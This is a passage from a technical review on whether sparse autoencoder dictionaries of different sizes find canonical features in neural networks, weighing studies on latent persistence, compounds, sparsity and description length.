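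Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10 percent. Different random seeds can't easily explain so many missing counterparts, because 94 percent of latents had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with some latent in another SAE of the same size.

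Leask and colleagues swapped reconstruction latents in whole groups, removing the similar latents from the smaller SAE and inserting the ones from the larger. This almost always reduced the number of active latents. Some of the new latents were close to several old ones at once, as "blue square" would be to "blue" and "square", a pattern that splitting alone would not produce.

Novel latents prove that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. Someone who believes in a canonical basis would expect a dictionary with 768 latents to be incomplete, but would also expect the squared error to stop falling at some dictionary size. On GPT-2, the improvement slowed but didn't stop. The first doubling reduced the error by 18 percent, and the last, from 49,152 to 98,304 latents, still reduced it by 6 percent. The dictionary became 128 times larger, while the average number of active latents stayed between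 35 and 44.

### Whether an interpretable decomposition shows a compound

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE latents are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 SAE's dictionary. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents" and explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions. It decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

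They then gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to choose that latent's explanation from five options. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing their directions with the closest ones from that SAE made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large dictionaries are often compositions of latents in smaller ones.

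The overlap between directions is not due to chance. By a rough calculation, four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would account for less than 10 percent of the squared length of an unrelated direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. But directions can overlap without being composed of simpler features. Suppose a network has four atomic features whose directions have a cosine of 0.4 with one another. The average of the four has a cosine of 0.74 with each, so it accounts for 0.74², or 55 percent, of each one's squared length. A meta-SAE could use this average as a meta-latent and account for the same share of squared length as the GPT-2 meta-SAE, although the four features are atomic by construction and their average is not.

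The resemblance to smaller dictionaries doesn't rule this out. An SAE with room for only one of the four features might learn the same average, and that average might look interpretable. If each of the four features represented a different scientist, someone reading the texts that activate the average would label it "scientist".

The unexplained 45 percent matters because a good enough meta-SAE would leave no remainder if the Einstein direction were only a sum of "scientist", "German" and "famous person". A perpendicular remainder with 45 percent of the squared length is about two thirds as long as the original direction. Some of it may be training error, and some may be general features that the meta-SAE had no room for. Some may be specific to Einstein, in which case the latent is a compound that includes an atomic feature the meta-SAE failed to find.

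The matching test can't distinguish these cases, because the four wrong answers were explanations of randomly chosen latents. "Science, fame and Germany" is enough to pick out Einstein from four unrelated topics. A harder version would use four other German scientists as the wrong answers. The decompositions also include some loose associations, such as "Californian cities" in the decomposition of the Android operating system latent.

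To show that "scientist" is a part of the Einstein latent, a researcher would need to find that the network varies the scientist component separately from the rest. For example, some texts might strengthen that component and leave the rest unchanged. Without such evidence, meta-SAEs give good reason to doubt that this dictionary's latents are atomic, but little evidence about whether the network has atomic features. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether it does, and note that their methods don't identify canonical units.

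### Directions that persist

Peng and colleagues agree that ordinary SAEs often learn compounds, but they blame dictionaries that are too small and codes that are too sparse. If they are right, common atomic features should appear in small dictionaries and remain in every larger one. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Google's gemini-embedding-2 produces vectors with 3,072 dimensions, and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b produces vectors with 4,096. They used about 90 million texts to train TopK SAEs of nine sizes, doubling from 512 to 131,072.

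They matched the directions of each dictionary one to one with those of every larger dictionary, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Of the directions in the dictionaries of size 4,096, 73 percent on the Gemini model and 69 percent on the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger dictionaries. For the Gemini model, retraining with a new seed provides a useful comparison.

| Dictionary size | k | Matched with a new seed at the same size | Matched in every larger dictionary |
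|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 92% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54% | 48% |

In the two larger dictionaries, changing the size loses few directions that a new seed would keep. In the smallest dictionary, however, at least 167 of the 512 directions reappear with a new seed but have no match in at least one larger dictionary. These directions depend on the dictionary size, and comparing seeds alone would wrongly suggest that they are canonical.

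As dictionaries grew, the number of latents for common properties stayed about the same, while the number of rare latents increased. When Peng and colleagues instead used k-means clustering, which assigns each text to exactly one group, all the groups shrank as their number increased. This difference is partly arithmetic, because the sizes of k-means groups must add up to the size of the dataset, while several latents can be active on the same text.

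When Peng and colleagues matched latents by the correlation of their activations instead of by direction, the share of persistent latents at dictionary size 4,096 fell to 60 percent on the Gemini model and 66 percent on the Nemotron model.

### Parents that vanish and return

Peng and colleagues looked for features in three known hierarchies: the first letters of words, cities within countries and continents, and the classification of species. For each category, they chose the latent and threshold that identified it best in one half of the data, then scored them on the other half. The average score at every level of each hierarchy was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. This result needs a control, because a larger dictionary offers more latents to choose from. Korznikov and colleagues found that a dictionary of random directions can predict concepts almost as well as a trained one.

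Some general features disappeared at intermediate dictionary sizes and then came back. For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the share of words that activated the Gemini model's latent for words starting with "a".

| Beginning of word | 512 latents | 2,048 latents | 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ah | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ab | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| ap | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| as | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

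The dictionary with 2,048 latents shows a clear case of absorption. It has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general latent mostly doesn't activate on inputs that one of them covers.

Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call molecules, learned directions that combine several atomic ones. Suppose a network has atomic features for pets, dogs and cats. If an SAE has one latent for these three features, it learns mostly the pet direction, with a little of the other two, and the latent is active for every pet. With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and neither is active for all pets. With three, it can learn all the atomic features, so one latent is again active for every pet.

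They describe the letter latents in the same way, using the directions of the largest dictionary as stand-ins for the atomic features. With 2,048 latents, the direction for "ab" is 0.85 times the atomic "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction. The direction of the general latent is 0.92 times the atomic "a" direction plus a little of "ah". By a rough calculation, both would match their atomic directions at a cosine threshold of 0.7, although one is a compound and the other fails to activate on most of the words it should. So matching directions across sizes can miss the changes that matter for atomicity. The analysis also can't show that the largest dictionary is atomic, because it assumes this.

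### Size and sparsity changed together

In their main series of SAEs, Peng and colleagues increased k along with the dictionary size, using k = 32 up to 4,096 latents, 64 up to 32,768, and 128 for the two largest. The latent for "a" was incomplete with k = 32 and intact again with k = 128, so either the larger dictionary or the larger k could have restored it. The return of the general latents is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that larger dictionaries eventually find the atomic features.

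They repeated the test with k = 128 at five sizes, and the loss disappeared. They suggest that splitting "may primarily be the result of over-constrained sparsity". The pets example shows why this is plausible. If dogs and pets have separate latents, a text about a dog needs two active latents. If the limit on active latents leaves room for only one, a combined "pet plus dog" latent is the better choice, however large the dictionary is. A larger dictionary has room for the atomic features, but only a higher k lets the SAE use them together. However, the evidence has a gap at 2,048, the size where the latent for "a" had lost most of its words, because the k = 128 series goes from 512 to 4,096.

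Raising k lowered the share of persistent directions in three of four comparisons. When Peng and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128 in the dictionary of 4,096 latents and left the larger dictionaries alone, the share fell from 73 to 59 percent on the Gemini model and from 69 to 64 percent on the Nemotron model. When they raised k from 64 to 128 in the dictionary of 32,768 latents, the share fell from 48 to 39 percent on Gemini but rose slightly on Nemotron. A small dictionary with a high k may mix features in other ways. Some of the decline may also come from comparing dictionaries with different values of k, because three of the five larger dictionaries still had k = 64.

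Sparsity affected the dictionary more than the seed did. On the Gemini model, two dictionaries of 4,096 latents shared 87 percent of their directions when only the seed differed, but 72 percent when k was 32 in one and 128 in the other. A comparison between dictionary sizes can therefore be misleading if k changes too. Keeping k fixed can also distort the comparison, because a value that suits one size may be too low or too high for another.

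### Why the two sets of results can both be right

Leask and colleagues argue that SAEs of different sizes don't converge on a canonical list of features, while Peng and colleagues find directions that survive every increase in size. These results are compatible partly because Leask and colleagues counted how many of the larger dictionary's latents were missing from the smaller one, whereas Peng and colleagues counted how many of the smaller dictionary's latents survived in the larger ones. On the Gemini model, 2,974 of 4,096 directions persisted, which is 73 percent of the smaller dictionary but only 2.3 percent of the 131,072 directions in the largest. The rest of the largest dictionary could be rare atomic features, compounds or a mixture.

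The sparsity levels also differed. The GPT-2 SAEs had around 40 active latents at every size, while Peng and colleagues' SAEs had as many as 128. If a typical activation vector at that GPT-2 layer combines more than about 40 features, larger dictionaries should form compounds even under Peng and colleagues' theory.

The networks also had different tasks. GPT-2's activation vectors are intermediate steps in predicting the next token, and they may contain information that later layers use but that doesn't correspond to any topic in the text. An embedding model's output summarises a whole text so that a search system can compare it with others, and it may well be closer to a sum of topics. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream, the main channel between a language model's layers, as a natural next test. Leask and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from this stream.

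Leask and colleagues' largest dictionary also had more directions per dimension of the activation space: 128, compared with 43 and 32 for the largest dictionaries on the two embedding models. Compounds might reappear on the embedding models if their dictionaries were larger.

### Whether larger dictionaries have cleaner latents

Two other studies measured latent quality without assuming that the largest dictionary is correct. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how reliably a latent activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. For each latent, they collected 15 activating examples, had a language model write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the latent. A latent with gaps caused by absorption should score poorly.

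Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. Sensitivity also fell with size for seven types of SAE when the number of active latents was held near 80. At a fixed size, it rose with the number of active latents, as one would expect if tight sparsity causes gaps. However, the scores for the two Gemma Scope sizes didn't overlap anywhere in the tested range of 20 to 200 active latents, so allowing more active latents, at least up to 200, didn't make up for the larger dictionary.

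The language model's texts were mostly good matches. Among the texts that failed to activate a latent, human judges could not tell 79 percent apart from the latent's real examples, compared with 83 percent for further real examples. But a narrow latent may depend on a distinction that a few short examples don't reveal. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude latents that were rare or that stopped responding when the text was shortened. This removed 51 percent of latents in the smaller dictionary and 79 percent in the larger, so the comparison covers only a minority of the larger dictionary.

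Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 SAEs and described another way in which a dictionary can be too large. They assume that a layer has an ideal number of concepts. On that assumption, an SAE with too few latents must omit or mix concepts, while one with too many must leave latents unused or give several to the same concept. They found cases where several latents share a concept, which they call feature sharding. Two latents have nearly the same dictionary direction but respond in different contexts. For example, one might respond to colour in one kind of sentence and the other to colour elsewhere.

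In an SAE with about 65,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M, for example, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". Their dictionary directions have a cosine of 0.74, but their encoder directions have a cosine of only 0.21. In a sample of text, the first latent was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Adding either dictionary direction to the model's activations changed its output in similar ways. Stitching would classify the two latents as similar because it compares dictionary directions, even though the latents divide the uses of one direction between them.

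Zhang and Wang also found that the latents with the largest share of total activation were slightly harder to explain than the others. A language model used each latent's explanation to rank three texts by how strongly they would activate it. It ranked all three correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the top quarter of latents and 64.1 percent for the rest, compared with about 17 percent for random guessing. The most active latents also had more near-duplicates. Any test that gives every latent equal weight may therefore overstate how explainable and distinct the most active latents are.

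Zhang and Wang's results favour larger dictionaries. They found that among small SAEs, those that reconstruct more accurately tend to have latents that are harder to explain. The correlation between reconstruction accuracy and explainability was −0.88 among SAEs with about 4,000 latents and −0.66 across all sizes. But latents in larger dictionaries also have more gaps, so they can be clearer while covering their concepts less completely.

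### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To find out whether tight sparsity is hiding atomic features, researchers would have to vary dictionary size and k independently on the same network. A reasonable design would use the GPT-2 layer that Leask and colleagues studied and one of Peng and colleagues' embedding models. Training five seeds for each combination of four dictionary sizes, from 1,024 to 65,536, and five values of k, from 16 to 256, would require 100 TopK SAEs per network. Gerasimov and colleagues trained almost that many on GPT-2 to study seeds alone. The larger dictionaries would need more training so that their rare latents activate on enough examples.

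For each combination, the experimenters would match latents by both direction and activation, from smaller dictionaries to larger ones and from larger to smaller. They would also check whether latents for known general categories have gaps in when they activate, and train a meta-SAE on each dictionary's latent directions. Every meta-SAE would need to train on the same number of directions, because 2,304 meta-latents can fit 4,096 directions far more easily than 49,152. The two explanations predict different results.

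| Change | If tight sparsity hides atomic features | If there are no fixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Larger dictionary, low k | Compounds form | Compounds form |
| Larger dictionary, high enough k | Existing latents stay the same and rarer ones appear | Latents keep splitting and recombining |
| Higher k, large dictionary | General latents lose their gaps, and the dictionary then stays the same over a range of k | Each k gives a different dictionary |
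| Meta-SAE, as k rises | Explained variance falls to the level for known atomic features | Explained variance stays above that level |

If the embedding model showed the first pattern and GPT-2 the second, both groups would be right about the networks they studied.

The last row of the table depends on synthetic data. The example of four overlapping features showed that a meta-SAE can explain part of an atomic direction, so the experimenters need to know how much it explains when the features are known to be atomic. To measure this, they would repeat the procedure on artificial vectors with known general and specific features, some of which overlap. They would also repeat it on a network with random weights to estimate how much of any pattern comes from the text.

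*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) shows why the synthetic control has to come first. It describes a plan to train 3,300 SAEs on data with a known dictionary, independently varying the dictionary size, the sparsity penalty and how often one feature occurs only together with another. In the 200 runs it reports, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered the whole dictionary or produced the expected merged latents. If SAEs failed in the same way on the synthetic part of the proposed experiment, unstable latents on GPT-2 would not be evidence about whether GPT-2 has atomic features. The experimenters would first need a method that passes the synthetic test, and ConSDL, which recovered the dictionary in all 16 of its synthetic tests, would be an obvious candidate.

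## Whether "canonical" should be relative to dictionary size

Leask and colleagues disagree with Peng and colleagues partly because "canonical" can mean several things. Under the strict definition, only one dictionary can be canonical, so a dictionary of 4,096 directions and another of 131,072 can't both be. Looser definitions allow both if they are related in the right way.

| Definition | What has to be true | What it gives up | What would refute it |
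|---|---|---|---|
| One absolute list | The features are finite in number, and a large enough dictionary has nothing left to add | Nothing | Latents with new information at every size, however large |
| One list per size | Each size has a single best dictionary | Any link between sizes | Two equally good dictionaries of the same size |
| A growing list | Larger dictionaries keep the earlier entries and add rarer ones | Completeness at any one size | A common feature that disappears for good |
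| Levels of detail | Each entry in a larger dictionary refines one entry in a smaller one | Atomicity | Entries that combine two coarser ones |
| No fixed list | Different tasks call for different sizes | Any claim about which units the network has | Very different tasks that all favour the same directions |

### One list, or one list for each size

A canonical list of features that doesn't depend on dictionary size is hard to test. The error of the GPT-2 SAEs was still falling at 98,304 latents, but a defender of the list can always reply that the network has more features than that. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats a layer's width as a limit on how much information it can transmit, which gives some reason to expect a finite list. But a very large number of rarely active features could carry the same information. To make the definition testable, its defenders would have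 to estimate in advance how many features a layer has.

Even an SAE with exactly as many latents as there are canonical features might not find them. The artificial data in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* had 256 features. SAEs with 256 latents matched 0.1 percent of these on average, while SAEs with 512 latents and otherwise identical settings matched 3.6 percent.

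Requiring one feature list per dictionary size is much weaker than requiring one list for all sizes. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would all give approximately the same dictionary and codes. This definition fixes the dictionary size, so it doesn't imply anything about other sizes.

A method can meet this standard without finding any real units. Suppose the data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and k-means has to represent them with a few cluster centres. The best positions are unique for each number of centres:

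- Two centres: 1/4 and 3/4
- Three centres: 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6
- Four centres: 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8

All successful runs at a given size would find the same centres, but the data contain no clusters, and adding one more centre would move all the others.

### A list that grows

Peng and colleagues' recovery principle (their Theorem 2) gives conditions under which a dictionary that is too small still contains some of the true features. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which the i-th most common feature is active, and let M be the number of features. Add up the shares of all the features beyond the m-th:

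T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

A dictionary of size m then recovers every feature for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C doesn't depend on m or M. Recovery means that some learned direction lies close to the feature's direction and some latent is active on almost the same inputs.

T(m) matters because a dictionary of the m most common features would have an error roughly proportional to it. Missing a much more common feature would produce a larger error. The theorem assumes that every input has exactly K active features, that the dictionary can also use K latents, that feature strengths vary fairly evenly, and that no feature always accompanies another.

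Peng and colleagues illustrate the last condition with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree without a sidewalk, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have worked better.

How much the theorem guarantees depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. Suppose they follow a power law with exponent 2, so that pᵢ = c/i² for some constant c. The tail T(m) is then about c/m, and the condition becomes

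i ≤ √(m/C)

With an exponent of 2 and C = 1, the guarantee covers about 128 features at a dictionary size of 16,384 and 362 at 131,072. With an exponent of 1.5, the number of features covered would grow with the cube root of dictionary size instead of the square root, giving about 25 features at 16,384, up to a constant. Under exponent 2, a dictionary would need about 100 million latents for the guarantee to cover the 10,000th most common feature.

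Far more directions persisted in measurements than the guarantee covers. With 4,096 latents, the guarantee covers 64 features, but 2,974 directions on the Gemini model persisted in every larger dictionary. With 32,768 latents, the guarantee covers 181 features, but 15,881 directions persisted.

One reason for the gap is that the theorem covers every dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the best, including some rather poor ones. If features have similar strengths, leaving out feature i adds roughly pᵢ to an error of roughly T(m). A dictionary of size 4,096 with an error 10 percent above the best could therefore leave out any one feature after about the 200th. There is no particular reason to expect a trained SAE to leave out such a feature, and in Peng and colleagues' simulations SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

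The other reason is that a persistent latent may be a compound, so persistence doesn't establish recovery. Still, the pattern of persistence fits the principle. In Peng and colleagues' dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92 percent of the time. But common latents also get more training examples, so we would probably see some of this pattern under other hypotheses too.

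The guarantee may not apply to language models, because it needs an exponent above 1. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured how often latents are active in two Gemma Scope SAEs. The frequencies fell with exponents of 0.74 and 0.57. They take this to suggest that feature frequencies have exponents of about 1.5 to 1.7, but their own formula gives the lower numbers. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, found that the frequencies of latents from document-search models mostly fall less steeply than word frequencies, whose exponent is close to 1.

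With an exponent of 0.7 and a million features, the features beyond the 16,384th have a combined frequency about 150 times that of the most common feature. If C = 1, the theorem guarantees nothing for a dictionary of size 16,384. The dictionary would need room for about 98 percent of the million features before the theorem covered even the most common one. But Michaud and colleagues point out that absorption and compounds distort latent frequencies, so the exponent for the features themselves is unknown.

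Michaud and colleagues also describe how a larger dictionary could fail to find many more features. If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, each new latent is best used to represent the next most common feature. But if a common feature is a curve or surface, an SAE may keep lowering its loss by using more latents to cover that feature more finely. In one of their simulations, a single feature of this kind took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

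### The order comes from the data

How often a feature occurs depends on the inputs as well as the network. A feature for organic chemistry might be among the hundred most common in chemistry papers but never appear in a collection of novels. A growing list is therefore relative to the input distribution as well as to dictionary size. Under Peng and colleagues' Corollary 2, two dictionaries trained on different data must share the features that are common enough in both. With exponent 2 and 16,384 latents, each dictionary's guaranteed list has about 128 features, but the two lists could overlap completely or not at all.

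The choice of data matters little if it changes only the order of the features. SAEs trained on the chemistry papers and on the novels would then find different parts of the same list, and a researcher could combine them. The network's own training data would be a natural default. The problem is more serious if the directions also change. If the direction for "acid" depended on whether the SAE was trained on chemistry or cooking texts, it would be unclear which direction belonged on the list.

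Strength also affects the order in which an SAE recovers features. An SAE that minimises squared error gains most from the features whose frequency times average squared strength is highest. A feature active on 1 percent of tokens with strength 3 contributes 0.09, while one active on 5 percent with strength 1 contributes 0.05. Peng and colleagues' assumptions keep strengths comparable. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that their ordered SAEs recover features in order of frequency. Their proof assumes that order instead of deriving it, and the two features above are a counterexample to the theorem.

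Ordered SAEs produce a growing list of features by design, so such a list is evidence of a canonical basis only if the dictionaries were trained separately. When there are fewer latents than dimensions and the directions must be perpendicular, an ordered loss returns the principal components in order of variance. The ordering may still help SAEs learn. On toy data with 100 features, the directions learned by ordered SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true directions, compared with 0.48 for ordinary SAEs.

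### Levels of detail

A common view is that dictionary size works like image resolution. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a small dictionary with a latent for punctuation in general and a large one with latents for commas and other specific marks. In this kind of hierarchy, a larger dictionary can replace the general latent with specific ones instead of keeping it and adding more, and the hierarchy doesn't need a lowest level.

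*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* says that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so feature splitting alone is poor evidence for or against a hierarchy in the network. Compound latents are more informative because they have no single parent. A latent for "blue square", for example, refines both "blue" and "square". The apparent compounds in GPT-2 SAEs are therefore evidence against a strict hierarchy there, though a higher k might remove them.

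Levels of detail can also exist within one dictionary. Peng and colleagues compared when latents are active and found 114,762 parent-child pairs in the largest Gemini dictionary, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. If general and specific latents coexist like this, a growing list describes them better than a sequence of levels. A version of the recovery principle treats a parent and its two children as a family that needs three entries. If the family is common enough, the principle guarantees latents that are active on the right inputs for all three.

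### Choosing the size for a task

Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise researchers to try several sizes and use the one that suits their task. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of medical image segmentation, compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as large as the number of dimensions. The smallest had broad, mixed latents and the largest had many that were never active, so the study used the middle size. Clavié and colleagues used 32,768 latents for document search and found that using more did not meaningfully improve results.

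These are sensible choices, and neither depends on how many features the network has. The advice is a policy, so no experiment could refute it. But if researchers with very different tasks kept choosing dictionaries that shared most of their directions, it would be wrong to conclude that the list of features is subjective.

### Letting compression choose the size

A rule that selected the size from the data would leave less to the user. The best-known candidate is minimum description length, which prefers whichever explanation allows someone to transmit the data in the fewest bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this to SAEs. The sender transmits a code for each activation vector and, once, the decoder. If L latents are active out of m, and each activation strength takes B bits, the code takes at most about

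L(B + log₂ m)

bits, because identifying each active latent takes log₂ m bits. A larger dictionary usually lowers L but raises log₂ m, so the best size could be somewhere in between.

For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would take about 2,006. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 for that dictionary because they multiply the two terms in the bracket, which their formula adds. With the corrected figure, the SAE still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin, and it is the only one of the three that loses information.

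The number of bits needed to send the dictionary also matters. In a sample of a billion tokens, a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation vector would need only 30 bits to identify each vector, far below 1,405, but each entry would take 5,376 bits to send. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the bits needed to send the decoder as negligible, which is reasonable if its size is fixed and the sample is large, but not if the aim is to choose the size. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) includes the model's own parameters in the total.

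If the total description length includes the dictionary, the best dictionary size depends on the sample size. A new entry that saves 20 bits each time it is active would save more bits than it adds to the dictionary after about 270 uses. A trillion tokens would therefore justify entries a thousand times rarer than a billion tokens would. The best size would stop growing only if there were eventually no more features in the network to add, which is the assumption behind an absolute list.

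*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) makes the choice of dictionary size part of training. Its loss includes a penalty for each dictionary entry equal to that entry's largest coefficient in the sample. Unused entries add no penalty, so training can determine the size, although the experimenter still sets the weight on sparsity.

Description length does have a clear minimum on images of handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes and sparsity levels that all had a squared error of 0.015. The narrow dictionaries contained small fragments of digits, and the widest contained nearly whole digits. The shortest description came from a dictionary of pen strokes that several digits could share.

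The experimenters chose the tolerance of 0.015, so to some extent they chose the dictionary size indirectly. A sender could avoid this by transmitting the error as well. If the errors follow a bell curve, halving their variance saves half a bit per dimension, or 384 bits for GPT-2. At about 22 bits per active latent, that saving would offset the bits needed for 17 more active latents. This method replaces the tolerance with an assumption about how the errors are distributed.

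Even the shortest description may not use the network's features. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10 percent of inputs. One dictionary has a latent for each feature, and another has three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both". Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate description length by adding up the bits needed to send each latent's on-off state separately.

| Inputs with both A and B | Two latents | Three latents |
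|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (independent) | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits |
| 5 percent | 0.938 bits | 0.859 bits |

Minimising description length avoids the compound when the features are independent, whereas minimising the number of active latents would not. But it selects the compound when the features often occur together, even if the network represents them separately. The result also depends on encoding each latent separately. With the best joint code, both dictionaries would need the same number of bits, because the activations in each determine those in the other. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify separate codes by arguing that people need to understand latents one at a time. That is a reason to prefer one description, but it isn't evidence about the network's units.

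*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows that the conflict between compression and pure features is general. Its analysis includes the number of active latents and the reconstruction error, but not dictionary size. Suppose features A and B occur together on 8 percent of inputs, and the dictionary has room for only one latent. A latent for A is active on 10 percent of inputs and leaves an average squared error of 0.10. A latent for "A and B", used only when both are present, is active on 8 percent and leaves an error of 0.04. The compound latent is better on both measures, by an amount that depends on how often the features occur together.

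A researcher could instead choose the dictionary size with the most interpretable latents, but this requires a reliable score for interpretability. Mencattini and colleagues derived conditions that any measure of mixed latents should satisfy. None of the widely used scores they tested on Gemma and GPT-2 clearly satisfied them, and automatic explanations did worse than much simpler measures.

### When relativity to size is harmless

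A set of features that changes with dictionary size can still describe something fixed. Two maps of a country at different scales show different numbers of towns, but a cartographer can produce the coarser map from the finer one. The equivalent test for dictionaries is whether a researcher can derive the smaller dictionary from the larger one and its codes, without training the smaller one.

If the dictionary is a growing list, a rule for deriving a smaller dictionary from a larger one only has to delete the rarest entries. If it is a hierarchy, the rule has to merge entries that share a parent. With either rule, two auditors using different sizes would see the same structure in different amounts of detail. If no such rule exists, "canonical at size 4,096" means only that one dictionary of that size scores best. The same is true of k-means centres on numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.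 The formula for those centres comes from the spread of the numbers, so if anything is canonical there, it is the interval.

The Gemini dictionaries partly pass. Deletion accounts for about 73 percent of the directions at size 4,096, and Peng and colleagues explain others as weighted sums of directions in the largest dictionary. For example, one latent responds both to "transform" and to the Transformers films, and they rebuilt its direction from 17 of the largest dictionary's 131,072 directions with a squared error of about 5 percent. By a rough calculation, 17 directions chosen in the same way from random ones would leave an error of more than 85 percent.

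But they found those 17 directions by fitting them to a latent they had already learned. A prediction would be more convincing. A researcher could use the frequencies, strengths and co-occurrences of the latents in the largest dictionary to calculate which 4,096 directions, including compounds, should give the lowest error, and only then train an SAE of that size. If the prediction matched the trained dictionary much better than a list of the 4,096 most common latents did, even the compounds would be a predictable effect of limited dictionary size.

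## Changing the method, the training data and the network

An experimenter can vary the dictionary size, the type of SAE and the text it is trained on without changing the network. A canonical basis should stay the same when the SAE's type or training text changes. Changing the network tests something different, because two networks could each have a canonical basis and share no features.

### Different methods

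A new seed changes only where training starts. If a wrong direction gives an SAE a lower loss than the correct one, every seed may lead to it, as with the "dog and animal" latent, which has a lower L1 penalty than the correct latent. There is no particular reason to expect the same mistake from a method without that bias, so agreement between methods can rule out errors that agreement between seeds cannot.

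Suppose one method finds the same 100 directions with every new seed, but only 80 are the network's features and the other 20 are artifacts of the method's biases. A second method with unrelated biases might find 60 of the 80 features and, by coincidence, one of the 20 artifacts. Of the 61 directions that both methods find, 98 percent are features, compared with 80 percent of the first method's list. Disagreement is less informative, since 20 of the 39 directions that only the first method finds are also features.

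How far this helps depends on how different the methods are. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE types by which activation vectors can make a latent active. For a ReLU or JumpReLU latent, these are all the vectors on one side of a flat boundary, so the latent can stand for a single concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, the latents compete to be among the k active ones, so the SAE can separate concepts by angle instead. But it uses the same number of latents on every input, which suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions.

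To see what happens when these assumptions fail, they trained the SAEs on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents that perfectly picked out a cluster far from the origin. For a cluster nearer the origin, which no flat boundary could separate from the rest, their best latents had an F1 score of at most 0.5. F1 combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the cluster that it covers, so a latent that is active on three equally common clusters instead of one would score 0.5. TopK did not do especially well on either cluster. In a second dataset, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and a TopK SAE explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only if k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

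Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE, which measures the distance from an activation vector to a set of learned points. It picked out both two-dimensional clusters perfectly. On activations from the image model DINOv2, its latents matched the ten image classes more closely than those of the other SAE types. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that SAE types are not interchangeable, because each can miss concepts that another finds.

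This is a good reason to expect methods to disagree if a network's concepts are clusters. It is weaker evidence about networks with a canonical sparse basis, because the artificial clusters are not sparse sums of fixed directions. But methods can disagree even when such a basis exists. For example, on Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data with equally common features, TopK succeeded while BatchTopK and JumpReLU failed.

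Some methods differ so much that their dictionaries are not directly comparable. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat a concept as a direction from methods that treat it as a point. The first kind can use any positive multiple of a dictionary entry, while the second can only take weighted averages of its entries. Suppose a network represents the size of a dog as a distance along one direction, from 1 for a small dog to 3 for a large one. A direction method needs only one entry to represent this, while a point method needs at least two, one at each end. If a researcher compared the entries by cosine similarity and required one-to-one matches, one of the two points would seem to have no counterpart, even though both dictionaries represent the same line.

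*Matching pursuit*

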